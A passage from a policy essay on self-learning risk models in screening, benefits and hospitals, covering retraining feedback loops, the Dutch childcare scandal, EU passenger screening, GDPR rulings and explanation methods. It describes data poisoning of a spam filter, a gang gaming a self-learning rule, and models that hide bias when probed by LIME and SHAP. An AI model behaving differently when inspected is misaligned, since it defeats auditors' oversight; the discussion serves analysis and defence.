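Medical models face a different feedback loop, because a good prediction can prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would die with ordinary care. Doctors give them extra treatment, and 20 die. A model retrained on these records learns that such patients have a 20% risk and may stop flagging them, so they lose the treatment that halved their death rate. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective made the same mistake without any retraining.

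In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this with about 130,000 admissions to critical care. They assumed that doctors acted on a model's predictions of death and sometimes prevented them, then retrained the model on the altered records. With recall held at 90%, the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. The studies in which retraining improved hospital models did not have this problem, because they replayed old records and no doctor had seen the predictions. They probably overstate how much retraining would help a model that doctors use. Hospitals can reduce the damage by recording which patients received extra care because of a flag, but they have to plan this before the first update.

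### Poisoned data and forgotten lessons

If a system learns from the cases it handles, an attacker can supply cases designed to mislead it, which is called *data poisoning*. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Blaine Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learned from the messages users received. They sent junk messages stuffed with ordinary words. After learning from these messages as examples of spam, the filter treated the words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. Control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

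A gang could use the same trick at an airport, extending the probing that Chakrabarti and Strauss described. Suppose a self-learning system rates a booking pattern by the share of past searches that found drugs, and officers found drugs on 3 of the 30 travellers they searched with that pattern, or 10%. If the gang sends 30 couriers with the same kind of booking and empty suitcases, and officers search them all, the rate falls to 5%, which may be below the threshold for a search. The gang would learn something from each clean search even if the rule were frozen, but here each one also changes the rule in the gang's favour. Someone who reviewed the data before an update might notice 30 similar bookings within a few weeks. Nelson and colleagues automated a similar check by measuring how each new message affected the filter's accuracy and discarding those that reduced it.

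Learning can also erase what a model knew. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to single digits, then to add two. After one round of practice adding two, it could no longer add one properly. The network stored both lessons in the same weights, so the new training overwrote the old. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and developers of large language models have to guard against it when they adjust a model after release.

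A model that learns only from recent cases loses the ability to detect older smuggling methods, but one that an agency rebuilds from its full archive does not. If smugglers abandon a method for three years, it disappears from the recent data and the model stops flagging it, so they can use it again. An agency can protect itself by testing every new version on a fixed collection of old cases and rejecting any that misses too many. A system that updates itself every night could in principle run the same test automatically, but the agency would still have to decide how many misses are acceptable and keep the collection up to date.

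### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The best-documented case of a government model that learned from its own checks comes from the Netherlands. Between April 2013 and November 2019, the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits staff should examine before payment. The model became notorious through the childcare benefits scandal, in which the office wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments, sometimes of thousands of euros. People often cite it as a self-learning algorithm that ran out of control.

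The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, calls the model self-learning in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), as did the benefits office's director and staff. The model compared each application with examples of correct and incorrect ones, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. The finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021), adds that the weights and cut-off points changed as new examples came in and could differ from month to month.

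The actual process was less automatic. Training produced a scorecard, a table of points for each indicator, and the office ran every application in a given month through it. The data protection authority obtained eight scorecards dated from March 2016 to April 2019. Staff supplied the new examples, and analysts chose which indicators to offer the model and removed those that were no longer useful. A computer set the weights in each retraining run, and the model stayed frozen between runs.

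It is less clear how far anyone reviewed the result. According to an earlier letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), staff evaluated the model's technical operation, the handling of cases and the yield, but the office did not think enough about the model's purpose or its output as a whole until late 2019. The office kept no documentation of training runs before March 2016. If the CJEU's test had applied, the model would probably have passed the lenient version, which excludes only systems that change with neither human intervention nor review, and might well have failed the strict one. The Dutch case is therefore better evidence of what happens when review is a formality than when no people are involved.

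The model also had a feedback loop. Its first training examples were mostly applications staff had already checked, including cases from the forerunner of a fraud blacklist. Later examples included applications the model had selected. Staff also checked every application from people on a separate watch list, and those results went into the training data. The office added some randomly chosen applications, the main defence against such a loop, but the letters do not give the number.

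Retraining reduced the effect of an indicator that the data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. Freezing the 2013 weights would have preserved its full effect. The indicator, which staff added in 2013, recorded whether the applicant was Dutch, and not being Dutch raised the score. Staff added it partly because of a recent fraud involving Bulgarians and partly because they believed that foreigners made more mistakes. As the model received more examples of correct applications from foreigners, the indicator lost its predictive value. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

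But the retrained model still used another indicator that had much the same effect, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office's own documentation described as a way to determine how long someone had been in the country. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official analysis from April 2022, found that the median age of the number was 2 years among the childcare applicants whom the model selected and 28 years among all recipients. The selected applicants had an average income of 14,948 euros, against 38,485 for all recipients, and 23% had a partner, against 86%. Some of this gap has an innocent explanation. People with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so have the most to repay when something is wrong.

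The training labels were a deeper problem. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the cases the model selected, which makes the model look very accurate. But until October 2019 the office applied the law so strictly that a missing document or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution could invalidate the whole claim. The office sometimes lost documents itself. In a later sample of files, 448 childcare applicants selected by the model had received a letter asking for evidence, and 221 did not reply in full. The office sent a reminder to only 71 of those 221. "Incorrect" in the training data therefore sometimes meant that a parent had not managed the paperwork, and each retraining would have made the model better at finding such parents.

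That sample comes from a follow-up study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), which found no sign that staff treated the model's selections more harshly than applications from other checks. According to the later *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the team that helped to start the scandal's group investigations of childcare providers and their customers added the model's risk scores to its assessments and could pass these on to the investigators. The Ministerie van Financiën had told parliament in December 2021 that those investigations had not used the model. About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected are among the officially recognised victims. The model sent poor and single parents into a harsh procedure more often than others, but the law and the officials who applied it made the procedure harsh.

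The office's planned replacement had no learned weights. Staff instead chose fixed indicators from experience, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, and meeting one of them was enough for an application to be selected. The caseworker knew the reason for the selection and told the applicant. The office tried this on 500 rent benefit applications in 2021. It also decided not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect claims, which suggests that it no longer trusted them.

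### How often to update

An agency that chooses reviewed updates still has to choose an interval. A simple model with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that an update removes all avoidable error, and that error then grows by r percentage points a month. If the agency updates every T months, the error has reached rT just before each update, so on average it is rT/2. Each review costs c, which comes to c/T a month. To add the two, measure c in the same unit as the error. A review with c = 4 is as costly as putting up with four extra points of error for one month. Then

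average cost = rT/2 + c/T

The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where a slightly longer interval would add as much error as it saves in reviews, that is, where r/2 = c/T². This gives

T = √(2c/r)

With r = 0.5 and c = 4, the best interval is √16, or four months.

| Months between updates | Average error (rT/2) | Reviews (c/T) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
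| 1 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 3.33 |

An agency that updates twice as often as it should, or half as often, raises its total cost only 25% above the minimum, so it does not need to know r and c precisely. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the drift rate, so drift four times as fast only halves it, to two months. Cheaper reviews also shorten the best interval, which is one argument for laws that let regulators approve a type of change in advance.

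The children's emergency model gives a rough estimate of r. Freezing it lowered AUC by 0.039 over five years, or about 0.065 hundredths a month. If the burden of one review were equivalent to losing four hundredths of AUC for a month, the best interval between reviews would be about eleven months. The daily bed error would give a different answer, because it grew much faster relative to its starting value.

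The calculation leaves out a lot. Real drift often comes in jumps, as it did at the call centre, so an agency may do better to monitor its error rates and update when they rise than to update on a fixed schedule. Updates also do not remove all the error. The children's model lost some accuracy even with weekly retraining, and an update based on poisoned data or on the system's own selections can increase the error. The cost of a review also varies, since a careful one takes longer and catches more. Finally, r may depend on T, because smugglers have more time to work out criteria that stay the same for longer.

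The model also assumes that one party bears both the cost of reviews and the harm from errors. In practice the agency pays for the reviews, while innocent travellers and victims of crime bear most of the harm. If the agency in the example counted only a quarter of that harm, it would act as if r were 0.125 and wait eight months between updates.

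## From lost accuracy to lost safety

Requirements for readable, hand-written or frozen criteria can lower a system's AUC. This harms people when it leads officers to let a smuggler through or search an innocent tourist. How often that happens also depends on the base rate, the threshold, how many flags staff can review and what follows a flag.

### One million travellers

Suppose an airport authority screens one million travellers, of whom 100 are smuggling drugs, and has enough staff to stop about 1% of the others. It can use a readable model with an AUC of 0.900 or a black box with an AUC of 0.917. This is roughly the gap the benchmarks imply between a readable additive model and a tabular foundation model.

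Converting AUC into recall requires an assumption about how the scores are spread. The standard one is two bell curves of equal width. Innocent travellers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and smugglers' scores have the same spread around a higher average, d. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The difference between a random smuggler's score and a random innocent traveller's also follows a bell curve, with average d and standard deviation √2. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

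AUC = Φ(d/√2), and therefore d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

This makes d 1.812 for the readable model and 1.959 for the black box. The threshold that flags 1% of innocent travellers is 2.326, and a smuggler scores above it with probability Φ(d − 2.326):

- readable model: Φ(−0.514) = 30.4%
- black box: Φ(−0.367) = 35.7%

Officers therefore find about 30 of the 100 smugglers with the readable model and about 36 with the black box. With either model they also stop 9,999 innocent people, so about one stop in 330 catches a smuggler with the readable model and about one in 280 with the black box.

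The authority could instead use the more accurate black box to stop fewer innocent people. It would still find 30 smugglers with the threshold raised to 1.959 + 0.514 = 2.473. About 0.67% of innocent travellers score above that, or 6,700 people, so officers would stop 3,300 fewer. If each stop takes ten minutes, that saves 550 hours of work. For the readable model to find 36 smugglers, officers would have to stop about 14,600 innocent people, 4,600 more than before. The same gap in AUC can thus mean more missed smugglers or more wrongful stops, depending on where officials set the threshold.

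| Share of innocent travellers stopped | Innocent people stopped | Smugglers found, AUC 0.900 | Smugglers found, AUC 0.917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 13 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 30 | 36 |
| 10% | 99,990 | 70 | 75 |

Stopping ten times as many people helps far more than switching models, but the authority would need ten times the staff and would stop about 90,000 more innocent travellers.

The number of smugglers caught also depends on the widths of the bell curves. Suppose smugglers' scores vary twice as much as everyone else's, because some couriers are obvious and others look like ordinary tourists. A model with an AUC of 0.900 then catches 61 of the 100 smugglers at the 1% threshold. If their scores vary only half as much as everyone else's, a model with the same AUC catches 4. This difference is ten times the one between the two models, so a model with a lower AUC may well catch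 more smugglers. To measure how much safety a mandate sacrifices, an agency should compare recall at the number of stops it can actually make.

Flagged smugglers are also caught only if the search finds the drugs. If a thorough search finds the drugs three times in four, about four of the five extra smugglers the black box flags are caught. Some of the people a system flags would have been caught without it.

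### The same models on a hospital ward

Now suppose that 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are about to get much worse, and the hospital uses models with the same two AUCs to warn staff about them. At the threshold that flags 1% of the other 800 patients, staff get 8 false alarms and find 61 of the 200 with the readable model or 71 with the black box. Almost nine in ten alarms are correct, compared with about one in 300 stops at the airport, and the higher base rate accounts for the whole difference.

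A ward would probably choose a lower threshold, since a false alarm takes a nurse a few minutes and a missed patient may die. If it accepts alarms for 10% of the patients who are not in danger, it gets 80 false alarms, and the weaker model finds 140 of the 200 patients in danger while the better one finds 150. The better model therefore finds 10 more patients per 1,000, or nearly 10,000 per million, whereas at the airport it found about five more smugglers per million travellers. A mandate that lowers AUC by 0.017 could do serious harm in the hospital and hardly any at the airport, unless each missed smuggler does enormous damage.

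The hospital's advantage shrinks if the system checks each patient repeatedly. Scoring 1,000 patients every hour for five days produces 120,000 scores, and a 1% false alarm rate then means about 1,200 false alarms for the same 200 patients. Staff who hear that many will start to ignore them.

### The passenger system's errors

The EU's real screening system also flags mostly the wrong people. In paragraph 106 of its 2022 ruling, the CJEU found that at least five out of six people identified by automated processing in 2018 and 2019 were incorrect matches, as individual review showed. It drew on the European Commission's 2020 review, which reported that 0.25% of passengers were flagged in 2018 and 0.04% were passed on to the authorities. Reviewers therefore rejected 84% of the flags that year. The 2019 shares were higher and imply a rejection rate of 81%, slightly less than five in six.

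The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021), which brings together national data protection authorities, applied the 2019 shares to the 924 million passengers on international flights in the EU in 2018. It estimated that the system would flag 5.45 million people a year and that reviewers would reject the matches for 4.44 million of them. The estimate is rough because countries were still connecting airlines to their systems. An officer usually rejects a wrong match at a desk, without police stopping the traveller, who may never find out, so the harm is usually smaller than it was for the 9,999 people in the airport example.

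Unlike the Commission, the German government counts database matches separately from hits on pre-determined criteria, which it calls "patterns". It counts several hits on one passenger and flight as a single case. It reports these counts in answers to parliamentary questions, which the Bundestag published as *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

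| Germany | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers count more than once) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from databases | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 (42%) | 100,406 (41%) |

Reviewers rejected about 146,600 cases in 2025. Even if all 4,615 cases flagged by patterns were wrong, patterns would have caused only about 3% of the errors. The rest came from comparing passengers with lists of wanted people and objects. These comparisons probably also caused most of the errors across the EU in 2018 and 2019, when some countries had barely begun to use criteria.

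Poor data explain many of the wrong database matches. According to *Passenger data at German police* (2021), similar names often cause hits, and booking records often lack a date of birth. One country told the Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because it could not confirm who the passengers were. In *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, blames the high error rate on the base rate. The error rate also depends on the chance of a wrong match, which better data can make far smaller. Adults have more than 20,000 possible dates of birth, so if 1,000 passengers share a name with a wanted person, probably none of them shares the date of birth too. Adding dates of birth would remove nearly all these errors, which no change of model discussed so far could do.

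Germany's figures suggest that the error rate can vary widely without a change in the kind of model. In 2019 reviewers rejected 98% of hits, keeping 1,960 of 111,588. *EU PNR Directive* (2022) puts the share of false alarms in 2021 at 88%. A later Bundestag paper reports that reviewers forwarded 87,845 of 441,608 hits in 2022, a rejection rate of 80%. By 2025 the rate was 59%. Part of this fall may come from a change in counting, since the older figures count hits and the newer ones count cases.

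None of these errors is evidence about machine learning, because the system that made them matched names against lists and applied patterns that officials had set. The errors neither support the ban on self-learning nor show what harm it does. Replacing the patterns with a learned model would not help passengers whose names happen to match a name on a list.

The German figures put an upper limit on the harm from wrong flags. Patterns flagged about one passenger in 38,000 in 2025, so a perfect learned model replacing them could have prevented at most 4,615 wrong flags, most of which might never have led to a stop. If the ban does serious harm, it must come from the offenders whom patterns miss. In the airport example, a threshold as strict as the German patterns would flag only 26 innocent people per million and find one or two of the 100 smugglers with either model, though bell curves are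 least reliable at such extremes. Lowering the threshold would therefore probably catch more smugglers than improving the model, but only if officers had time for the extra checks.

### Who bears the cost

False positives harm innocent travellers and misses harm the victims of later crimes, but neither group sets the threshold. False positives are also unevenly distributed among innocent travellers. Suppose one traveller in ten belongs to a group whose ordinary bookings look a little more suspicious, perhaps because its members often pay cash or visit relatives on a route that smugglers also use. If their scores average half a standard deviation higher than other innocent travellers' scores, the 1% threshold flags 3.4% of them. They make up 10% of travellers but 27% of those wrongly flagged.

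A higher AUC may not shrink this gap, because a model can get better at ranking smugglers within each group while still scoring one group too high overall. The same people also tend to be harmed repeatedly. For example, a frequent flyer who shares a name with a wanted person may trigger a hit on every trip.

Human review can widen the gap. In Verfassungsblog, Thönnes and Vavoula point to studies suggesting that people more readily accept a computer's result when it fits their own prejudices. If reviewers reject 80% of the wrong flags in general but only 60% of those for the suspicious-looking group, its innocent members are nearly seven times as likely as others to be referred to the police. The review would make the system more accurate overall but less fair.

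According to Biltgen, the CJEU requires units to define criteria that wrongly identify as few innocent people as possible. But Thönnes and Vavoula object that the Court never said how many false positives would make screening disproportionate, and did not address the base rate problem although it came up at the hearing. The directive's ban on processing data about ethnic origin or religion also makes it hard for a unit to check whether its errors fall mainly on one ethnic or religious group. The unit could still compare error rates by age, sex or nationality where its records contain them.

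### The missing count of missed threats

Far less is public about the offenders whom screening misses. The CJEU acknowledged that there could be false negatives but gave no figure. The Commission cited 13 case studies to support its claim that screening works. In one, a courier carrying four kilograms of heroin, previously unknown to the police, matched criteria that officials had written after arresting other smugglers. This is good evidence that fixed criteria can catch an offender, but it does not show how many they miss. In another case, screening led police to a fugitive with a six-year prison sentence. The EDPB objected that an ordinary border check would have identified him, so the system had only given the police more time to prepare.

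Arrest rates can also be misleading. A system that caught every wanted person and flagged nobody else would still make few arrests per record, because nearly all passengers are innocent. A report on Germany's 2024 results, heise online's *BKA*, calls the success rate very low because 548 million data records led to only 1,525 arrests. The share of wanted travellers who got through would be more useful, but the government's answer does not give it.

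Germany does publish outcomes for people already on a wanted list. In 2025, officers found the right person in about 12,800 cases, and 1,556 of those people were wanted for arrest. For pattern cases, the government publishes the total but not how many survived review or led to an arrest.

Some police units may not know either. The Commission found that in some countries the authorities that receive flagged cases rarely tell the unit what became of them. These authorities cite confidentiality, unfinished investigations and data protection, and in one country they thought national law gave no basis for such feedback. Without feedback, a unit cannot tell which of its criteria work and would have few reliable examples for training a model.

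No EU institution or government appears to have published an estimate of how many threats screening has missed because the ruling excluded self-learning systems. A unit could attempt one by running a learned model and the current criteria on the same old bookings, letting each flag the same number, and counting the known smugglers each found. But most known smugglers were identified through the current criteria, a watch list or a tip, so the comparison would favour the current system.

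Random searches would avoid that bias, but at a base rate of 100 per million they would find only one smuggler per 10,000 people searched. Reliably telling a recall of 30% from one of 36% would take several hundred smugglers, and so millions of searches. Cases found in other ways, such as by sniffer dogs or foreign police, are a more practical sample, though they have their own biases. According to the European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)* page, the Commission is evaluating the directive again. It could at least ask every country how many criteria hits survive review and how many lead to an offender, figures that Germany leaves out.

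## Whether fixed criteria make decisions easier to review

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), its ruling on passenger data, the CJEU based its limit on self-learning on the need for review as well as the directive's wording. Paragraph 195 treats review as a single activity that opacity would defeat, but three people review a flag for different purposes. The officer at the passenger unit decides whether the traveller may be involved in a serious crime, the traveller decides whether to complain and about what, and a judge decides whether the authorities acted lawfully, including whether their criteria discriminate.

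### When a score is already the decision

EU law on what counts as a real human check comes mostly from disputes about credit scores. With a few exceptions, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits leaving decisions that seriously affect a person to a machine alone. SCHUFA, a major German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. It described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

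In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself a decision when its recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On any narrower reading, the agency that calculated the score would not have to explain it because the agency had not decided anything, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score was calculated.

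The GDPR does not cover police work, which has its own data protection directive, so the ruling applies to passenger units only by analogy. But if officers forwarded nearly every flag, the software would in effect be making the decisions there too.

Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, collects national decisions on when a human check is too weak to count. A Portuguese university planned to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and scored how likely each was to be cheating, with professors deciding whom to investigate. In 2021 the Portuguese data protection authority rejected the argument that the professors' role made the process human, because they had no guidance on interpreting the scores and might routinely confirm them. The Spanish authority reached the opposite conclusion about Caixabank that year because the bank's employees used their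 own judgment on loans and prices. It still fined the bank 6 million euros, partly for telling customers too little about their profiles.

In both cases, the authorities looked at whether the reviewer had their own criteria and a real chance to disagree. Neither outcome depended on whether the software was readable. The CJEU requires passenger information units to have objective review criteria, which also give reviewers their own basis for disagreeing.

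Applying a readable rule can still count as automated decision-making. In 2019 the Finnish data protection authority applied the GDPR to a lender that automatically rejected applicants based on age. The rule was easy to criticise because it was readable. The authority could see that age alone does not show whether someone is able or willing to pay.

### What the person affected can find out

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her a bad risk. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, but the information it sent suggested that she had very good credit. Equal weighting is a simple formula, but it did not help her because it did not match the rating the phone company had used.

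The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that a woman assessed by a credit agency had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must let her understand which of her data it used, however complex the system is. It must also explain why the actual result differed from the one it sent her. For this kind of profiling, a national court may accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

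An explanation of that kind, called a *counterfactual*, does not require a readable model. In the points score from the first section, a traveller who pays cash for an unusual route scores 7, and the threshold is 6. With a card payment, the traveller would have scored 4. If a unit uses a neural network instead, it can check whether a card payment would have changed the result by changing the payment field and running the network again. The answer is exact if the unit has kept the traveller's record and the version of the network it used that day. With a tabular foundation model, the unit also needs the same example rows.

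However, counterfactuals leave a lot out. A card payment, a return ticket or an earlier booking might each have prevented the hit, and the unit chooses which of these to report. Counterfactuals also help smugglers, because each one reveals more than a test flight would. This is a good reason for the CJEU's compromise in the passenger case, which lets the authorities withhold the criteria until a dispute reaches court.

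The judges treated trade secrets similarly. A company that wants to protect its method must show the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case. A national law cannot replace that weighing with a general exemption for trade secrets, as Austria's did.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the customer to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's proposal. She may therefore get an explanation that she can follow but cannot check, so a judge or regulator has to check it.

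Secrecy can leave people just as helpless when no computer is involved. The legal scholar Evelien Brouwer writes in Verfassungsblog that people refused a visa because of another EU country's objection often learn neither the reason nor which country objected. Brouwer asks how a traveller whom officials keep off a flight could judge the chances of winning a discrimination claim without seeing the criteria.

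### Do readable models help people catch mistakes?

The officer has to spot the system's errors, and researchers have tested whether a readable model makes people better at this. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) ran randomised experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its inputs and prediction. The models otherwise worked identically.

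In an online experiment on estimating apartment prices, participants who saw the weights of a small model were better at predicting its output but no better at following it when it was right. They were also worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake by the model, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Officers with training and experience may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that an officer who can read a model will catch its errors.

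Simplicity also helped less than one might expect in other experiments. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), participants tried to identify the more accurate of two black-box models, and the number of features had no detectable effect on their success (estimate 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), by Andrew Bell, Ian Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, tested models for two public-policy problems by asking people to predict a model's output, name its most important feature, and rate their own understanding. Black boxes could be as easy to understand as interpretable models, partly because extra information about a model sometimes confused people.

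The choice of features may matter more than the type of model. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, asked people how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about phone customers and one about medical signs of smoking. They then trained random forests on five features each, choosing either the most informative features or ones that were both informative and easy to understand. Participants read short written explanations of the forests' predictions. The easier features made no significant difference when participants rated explanations one at a time, but in side-by-side comparisons participants preferred explanations with easier features more often than chance. The forests using those features lost little accuracy. These results don't show that easier features help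 people find errors, but an agency could use such features and still keep a black-box model.

The policy scholar Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed systems look legitimate without fixing them. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The bail research supports Green's doubts about human oversight, since nine judges in ten did worse than the score when they overrode it.

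Human review appears to work best when the reviewer has information that the system lacks. In 2025, reviewers in Germany rejected 59% of the cases flagged by the passenger system, which seems to contradict Green, but nearly all of these cases were database matches, which an officer can usually settle with a passport. The few judges who did better than the bail score also seem to have used information that it lacked.

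An officer reviewing a hit on pre-determined criteria may have only the booking that the system has already processed. A list of the features that triggered the hit would focus the officer's attention, but access to the traveller's earlier trips would probably improve the decision more.

### How post-hoc explanations work

A unit that wants the accuracy of a black box can give the officer a post-hoc explanation of each hit. LIME, a popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of the booking and records the black box's score for each. It then fits a simple points score to those results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Another method, Anchors, looks for a rule that is enough to produce the result almost regardless of the other features. Sweden's data protection authority wanted something similar from Klarna, a bank it fined in 2022. Mike reports that Klarna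 had listed the kinds of data it used but not the circumstances that always led to a refusal.

SHAP, probably the best-known method, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. Suppose a model gives the average traveller a 2% risk. Cash payment alone raises it to 3%, an unusual route alone raises it to 4%, and both together raise it to 11%. If SHAP adds cash first, cash contributes 1 percentage point and the route 8. If it adds the route first, the route contributes 2 points and cash 7. SHAP averages the two orders and credits cash with 4 points and the route with 5. These add up to the full 9-point rise, but they don't show that most of it occurs only when both features are present.

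Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. One that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which those are. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin thinks the real formula may instead use age in a way that the simple one could not represent.

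This objection does not apply to counterfactuals, because rerunning the model gives its actual answer. It does apply to LIME and to general summaries built from SHAP. (The written reasoning of a language model raises a similar doubt.)

An agency could also mislead a court deliberately. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, list vulnerability to manipulation among the main criticisms of these explanation methods. LIME and SHAP often test a model on artificial cases that can look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that detected the artificial cases and showed no bias on them, but discriminated by race on real people. A judge should therefore be wary when the agency has chosen both the model and the method for explaining it.

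### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer's test rebuilds a model's predictions from its explanations and also measures how much of the model's accuracy remains. In September 2026 they reported results for four kinds of black-box model on 13 real data tables, using one curve per feature and fitting nothing else except a baseline. One method of producing the curves, partial dependence, sets a feature to the same value in every case, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values.

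| Predictor | AUC for the real outcome | Variation in the black box's output reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 | 100% |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 | Not applicable |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 80% |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 70% |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.883 | Not applicable |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 54% |

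The predictor rebuilt from SHAP keeps most of the black box's accuracy, scoring only 0.022 lower, but the one rebuilt from LIME does worse than a plain linear model. Selbæk and Hammer think the results lean towards using a black box with explanations, since an agency keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what an interpretable model would show.

For review, though, the last column matters more. Someone who contests a flag needs to know why the system produced it, but the SHAP curves miss a fifth of the variation in the system's output. The additive model's curves capture all of the variation in its own output because they make up the model.

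Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's lead over the additive model to its use of feature combinations, which curves for single features cannot show. In the airport example, a lead of this size meant about five more smugglers flagged per million travellers. An officer who relied on the curves would find those extra flags the hardest to understand and might dismiss them. The unit could then lose much of the accuracy it chose the black box for.

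The 80% figure makes explanations of a single case look worse than they are, because the SHAP amounts for one traveller add up to that traveller's score. The loss appears when someone applies what they have learned from some travellers to another, as a judge must do to check whether the unit treats similar people alike. In other ways the test overstates how useful the explanations are. Selbæk and Hammer excluded one table because the partial dependence curves for one of the black boxes predicted far worse than a constant guess. They also note that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be useless to a person.

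### What each check requires

| Question | Who asks it | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the wanted person, and is the booking record correct? | Officer | Passport data and other records |
| Does the flagged behaviour make this traveller a reasonable suspect? | Officer | Readable reasons for the hit, plus other information about the traveller |
| Would different data have changed the result? | Traveller | The stored version of the system and the stored record |
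| Is the authority's account of the result true? | Judge or regulator | The stored version and record |
| Does the system flag one group too often? | Judge or regulator | Counts of flags and errors for each group |
| Are the criteria justified? | Judge | Readable criteria and the officials' reasons for them |

Answering the two questions that depend on storage requires an archive of past versions and records, not a frozen system. The Austrian customer had this kind of problem because she needed proof of which calculation the agency had actually used, and a readable formula could not provide it.

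An auditor can count flags by group without being able to read the system or see its criteria, but the counts are easier to interpret if the criteria stay the same for a while. Germany's patterns flagged 4,615 cases in 2025, or about 89 a week. Suppose a group makes up 10% of travellers and the patterns flag its innocent members 30% more often than other people. In one week the auditor would expect 11 cases from the group instead of 9, a difference that could easily be chance. Over a year of unchanged criteria, the auditor would expect about 580 instead of 460, which is very unlikely to be chance. If the criteria changed every week, the auditor could add up the weeks and show that the system as a whole disadvantaged the group, but could rarely show which version was responsible.

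Only the questions about suspicion and justification require a judge to understand the criteria. A judge cannot tell from error rates alone whether the criteria target people who can reasonably be suspected, as the CJEU requires. Paragraph 195 is therefore right about opacity on these two questions, whether or not the system learns in use.

Even then, a readable model gives the judge only part of what they need to review a decision. Mike cites the legal scholar Hubková, who distinguishes explaining how a system works from giving legal reasons for a decision. A points score shows that paying cash adds 3 points, but not why the police are allowed to treat people who pay cash as more suspicious. An official has to supply that reason, and can do so only if they know that the system counts cash payments.

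## Laws that let a model change only in approved ways

The passenger data directive requires police units to set their criteria in advance, while some other laws let developers set the permitted changes in advance. Developers describe how a model may change and how they will test each new version, and the model can then change within those limits without new approval. The American rules for medical devices are the most detailed version of this approach, and the EU's AI Act has a looser one. The European rules for aircraft and machinery instead start from the frozen model or from the physical hazard.

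### Change control plans for medical devices

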